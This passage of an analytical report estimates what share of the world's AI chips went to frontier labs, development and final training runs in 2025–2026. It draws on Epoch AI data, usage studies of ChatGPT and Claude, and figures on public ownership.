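The frontier labs do some of this work too. Epoch AI says it has no definition that separates frontier AI from other uses such as image and video generation, so the five labs' total presumably includes OpenAI's video models but not those of a specialist video company.

Evo 2 is close to what Huang means by science. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data because they worried that somebody could use the model to design dangerous viruses. A biology model may use a ten-thousandth of the world's chips and still carry some of the risk that worries people about frontier labs.

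### Governments and universities

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on public ownership. It uses company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public records to identify systems with AI chips on a single campus. It includes only those that had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's largest system when they started up, and classifies each owner as public (a government or university), private or mixed.

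| Share of AI supercomputer performance | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | under 40% | about 80% |
| Governments and universities | about 60% | about 15% |

In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips that scientists in many fields used. It was good evidence at the time that big AI clusters were mainly for science. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the later edition of the dataset, still puts companies' share of computing power at 80%. It reports that companies' total computing power grows 2.7 times a year, against 1.8 times for the public sector. If those rates held, the public share would have fallen below a tenth by late 2026.

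The 15% public share is probably too high. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues think it covers governments much better than companies, which publish less. If it included every public system, the true public share would be 1.5% at 10% coverage and 3% at 20% coverage. However, the dataset leaves out small university clusters, which would raise the share, because a system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to qualify in early 2025. Anything from 2% to 15% seems possible, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

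Public ownership also doesn't show that a use is benign. The largest public system in the dataset is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 22% of the performance of Colossus. It mainly simulates American nuclear weapons so that the government can maintain them without test explosions. Many people consider that a responsible use, but some don't, and it is more contentious than the CT scanner in Nvidia's blog post.

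Nvidia classes government demand as "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, or about $29 billion if that share is applied to its data-center revenue for the fiscal year. Companies own most of this hardware, so the 15% overlaps with purchases by cloud companies and doesn't measure public ownership. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, classifies 59% of such projects as building infrastructure, 32% as developing or adapting large AI models, and 9% as collecting data. These percentages are shares of the number of projects, so a small translation model counts as much as a huge data center, but they show that many governments want large models of their own.

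Some sovereign projects will serve frontier labs directly. Epoch AI's table of clusters lists OpenAI as the user of a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with mixed public and private ownership, and the French developer Mistral as the user of a planned site of the same size in France. For others, such as a planned 500-megawatt project in Saudi Arabia, the table lists no user.

The use of chips for surveillance is harder to trace. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs, which the company disputed. SenseTime also runs a large AI data center in Shanghai and develops language models, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of its chips were used for face recognition even if they knew how many it owned.

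Companies that train frontier models also do military work, so that work isn't confined to the remaining chips. In 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

The frontier labs' chips that serve customers are less alarming than they may seem, even if the remaining chips are less harmless than they look. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI researchers and academic economists, used software to classify a sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and computer programming only about 4%.

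Claude's users are different. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of requests through its programming interface were about coding and mathematics. Much of the rest was education, office work and research.

Both companies studied their own customers, and the ChatGPT study left out business accounts. Neither study sorted requests by intent, so asking a model to find a security flaw counts as coding whether the person owns the software or wants to break into it. The studies are decent evidence that most requests are ordinary. They are weak evidence about what most of the serving chips are doing, because a coding agent that works for an hour uses far more computing than a request for a recipe.

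OpenAI splits its computing power roughly evenly between development and serving, which implies that about 870,000 H100-equivalents were used for serving at the end of 2025. That is slightly more than the estimate for Meta's entire core business. Anyone who counts Instagram's recommendations as benign has equally good reason to count most of ChatGPT's answers as benign.

### How much has no known use

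The next table breaks down the remainder by use, as far as the evidence allows. The first two rows are Epoch AI's middle estimates, and the third applies the range of 1.5% to 15% to all working chips.

| Use | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommendations and other core products | 0.8 million | 8% |
| Google's own products outside DeepMind | 0.7 million | 7% |
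| Governments and universities | 0.2–2.4 million | 2–24% |
| No use assigned | 5.9–8.1 million | 60–82% |

The last row is 37–50% of the world's working AI chips. It covers almost all other customers of the AI clouds and hyperscalers, the Chinese companies, the smaller model developers, and Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work. The Tesla, MiniMax, Z.ai and Evo 2 examples together would account for about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 2% of the row.

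Most of these chips probably do routine commercial work, because most of the companies that can afford to rent them are ordinary commercial companies. This guess is reasonable, but it is based on general knowledge of the economy, not on records of what the chips computed. Even if it is right, the remaining chips could support other uses, including large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so a few percent of the unassigned chips would be enough for several.

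## A combined estimate of the frontier training share

The frontier labs' chips are easier to sort by use than other chips because there are estimates of how many the labs have, how much of their computing goes to development, and how much of that goes to final training runs. Multiplying these estimates gives a share for each definition of frontier training. Outsiders can't tell how most of the other chips are used.

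1. Epoch AI's median estimates give the five labs 6.13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million working worldwide. That is 38%.
2. Development took about 50% of OpenAI's computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at least 66% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Multiplying 38% by these shares gives 19% and 25%.
3. Final runs took 10% of OpenAI's development spending and 23% of MiniMax's, as Denain and Wu estimated. A tenth of 19% is about 2%, and 23% of 25% is about 6%.

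The five labs ran about 38% of the world's AI chips, using 19–25% of them for development and 2–6% for final training runs. These figures are this report's own calculations and do not appear in any of the sources. Their accuracy depends on the inputs, which come from different years and companies.

### Mixed dates and units

The 38% figure is for chips on a single day, 31 December 2025. OpenAI's 50% covers all of 2025, and Anthropic's 66% covers the first half of 2026. The 10% figure is from 2024, when OpenAI's development budget was about a fifth of what it may be in 2026. MiniMax isn't one of the five labs.

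The 38% also measures computing power, while the other inputs measure money. A share of spending equals a share of chips only if a lab pays the same price for all its computing. Suppose a lab spends $50 on development and $50 on serving customers, but pays 1.5 times as much for each serving chip, perhaps because it rented those chips at short notice. Serving then gets two-thirds as many chips as development, so development gets 60% of the chips for 50% of the money. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 could have made development's share of chips larger than its share of spending, if that computing was mostly used to serve customers.

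### Labs that publish no split

OpenAI and Anthropic hold 48% of the five labs' computing power. Step 2 assumes that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta divide theirs similarly, though none of them publishes a split. The next table replaces that assumption with whatever evidence exists for each lab.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Used for development | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 0.87 million | Even split reported for 2025 |
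| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.71 million | 60% of 2025 compute spending |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | about 1.0 million | Alphabet's shared research budget |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.48 million | Growth in SpaceX's computing costs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0–1.00 million | None |
| Total | 6.13 million | 3.06–4.06 million | |

The Anthropic row uses the split that Epoch AI took from press reports. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from a $16.8 billion expense line in Alphabet's 2025 spending, which is mostly shared AI research. Google uses its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so an H100-equivalent probably costs it less than $1 an hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went to computing, it would pay for around a million H100-equivalents all year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because nobody outside Google knows how much of the money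 went to salaries.

The SpaceXAI figure is even weaker. SpaceX's listing documents show that its AI segment's infrastructure and cloud costs rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion under research and $0.41 billion under cost of revenue, so research accounted for 78% of the increase. However, those costs include those of the social network X and exclude GPU depreciation, which rose by another $1.67 billion.

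Development accounts for 19% of the world's working chips if Meta's lab did no development, and 25% if it did only development. This range matches the one from step 2 partly by luck. The combined share would be 16% if DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta each used 30% of their chips for development, and 26% if each used 80%, so the lack of published figures on how these labs divide their chips matters less than it might seem.

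### A larger or smaller stock

The number of working chips matters more, because nobody knows how long new chips take to start running. If they start immediately, 20 million H100-equivalents would be working, of which the labs' 6.13 million would be 31% and their development would use 15–20%. If they take six months, 12 million would be working, the labs would have 51%, and development would use 26–34%.

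Correcting DeepMind's and Meta's chips for the wait as well gives the labs 36% of the larger stock and 47% of the smaller one. The share used for development is then 18–24% of the larger stock and about 24–31% of the smaller one.

The estimated number of chips sold can also change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large revisions in early 2026. In January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, after experts advised it that Google had moved to newer chips faster than it had assumed. That adds about a million H100-equivalents to the fleet Google held at the end of 2025. In March, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, because Amazon had published a figure. Each Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so this removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. The revisions mostly canceled out, but if both had been in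 the same direction, the total would have changed by roughly a tenth.

Smaller omissions affect the estimate in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so adding other makers' chips would lower the labs' share. Removing retired chips would probably raise it.

Development would use more than half of the world's chips only if several estimates were wrong in the same direction. The five labs would need to have about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of the plausible range, and put 80% of their computing into development, while only 12 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide.

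### Why one run is so much smaller than 2–6%

Counting chip time is one way to check the lowest line of the estimate. Grok 4's final run used 0.18% of the chip time that 16 million H100s provide in a year. The estimate of 2–6% is 11 to 33 times that share.

Part of the difference is that a run uses its chips for only some of the year. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Data center size has also limited runs. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data center in mid-2025, built by Amazon for Anthropic, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A run using that whole site for nine months would have used 1.4% of the annual capacity of the chips of late 2025.

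The main reason is that the 2–6% covers every final run at five labs. Still, 33 runs as large as Grok 4 in a year is hard to believe, since Grok 4 is the largest run with a published estimate. Some of the excess comes from applying the 31 December chip count to the whole year. If the labs' fleets grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.46 million to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, they averaged about 3.3 million. At that average, 2–6% would be enough for about 6 to 18 runs of Grok 4's size. Six is believable for five labs that each released several models, although most of those models probably took much less computing than Grok 4.

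The lower end of the range is therefore more likely. The upper end also depends on MiniMax's video models, and without their final runs it falls from 6% to 3%.

The definition of a final run also leaves out some very large runs. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Meta never released the model, so the run counts as development, even though it was the kind of model that critics of the chip sellers worry about. This is another reason to prefer the development figure.

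### From the stock to new output

The figures so far cover all the chips in use, including some sold years ago. Recently added chips are a better guide to what sellers are doing now. OpenAI is the best-documented case.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 a year later, an increase of about 1.36 million. It also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the working stock tripled to 16 million, it started the year at 5.3 million and grew by 10.7 million.

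1.36 million ÷ 10.7 million ≈ 13%

OpenAI's share of the stock rose from 7% at the start of the year to 11% at the end. When OpenAI grows faster than the world does, its share of the added chips must be higher than its share of the stock. The size of the difference depends on the uncertain figure for 2024, though. By Epoch AI's estimates from cloud spending, OpenAI took 10.6% of the added chips and held 10.3% of the stock, so the two shares were nearly equal.

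For development alone, OpenAI's share of new chip output is close to its share of the world's stock, even with the larger growth figure. Applying OpenAI's development shares, about 70% in 2024 and half in 2025, to its chips at the end of each year gives about 270,000 H100-equivalents for development in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025. The increase of 600,000 is 44% of the chips OpenAI added, so more than half of its new chips went to serving users. It is also just under 6% of the chips the world added, close to OpenAI's development share of the world's stock, about 5.4%.

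The table below gives the shares for all five labs. The first three columns use the corrected chip counts, and the last uses the 4.66 million H100-equivalents that the labs added in 2025. All four columns use the same development and final-run percentages, so the last may slightly overstate development's share if other labs' spending shifted toward serving customers as OpenAI's did.

| What counts as frontier training | 20 million working | 16 million working | 12 million working | Added in 2025 (10.7 million) |
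|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the five labs run | 36% | 38% | 47% | 44% |
| All development compute | 18–24% | 19–25% | 24–31% | 22–29% |
| Final training runs | 2–5% | 2–6% | 2–7% | 2–7% |

The estimate depends far more on the row than on the column. Counting everything the labs do gives a share at least six times as large as counting only final runs, whatever one assumes about the stock. "Added in 2025" means chips that started working that year. With a three-month wait between sale and use, makers sold them between October 2024 and September 2025.

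### What moved in 2026

Epoch AI hasn't published a full set of estimates for the five labs after December 2025, but there is enough evidence to say which way most of the inputs have moved.

The labs' share of the stock has probably risen, because Epoch AI finds that compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the amount of new capacity added worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 2026 would add about 27 million H100-equivalents and bring the working stock to 43 million. The five labs would have 43% of that stock if their chips tripled during the year and 57% if they quadrupled.

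Epoch AI sees signs that supply grew more slowly for part of the year, but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recognized no sales of Rubin chips by the end of July. Those it has sold since will raise the world total once they are installed, and the labs' share will depend on how many of them the labs get.

The development share is harder to judge. Anthropic's rose in early 2026 and probably fell in the third quarter. Customer demand has certainly grown, which should push more chips toward serving. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). But newer chips are also much better at serving. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents is growing 4.6 times a year,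 against 2.6 times for computing power, so the labs could serve many more requests without a matching increase in chips.

Use inside the labs has the opposite effect. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, but this use counts as development, and any growth in it makes final runs a smaller share of the total.

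These changes could partly offset each other. If the labs' share of the world's chips rose to 51%, as the industry's 2025 growth rates would imply, and the share of their chips used for development fell to 40%, development would take about 20% of the world's chips, close to the 2025 estimate. Final training runs would take a tenth of that, again about 2% of the world's chips.
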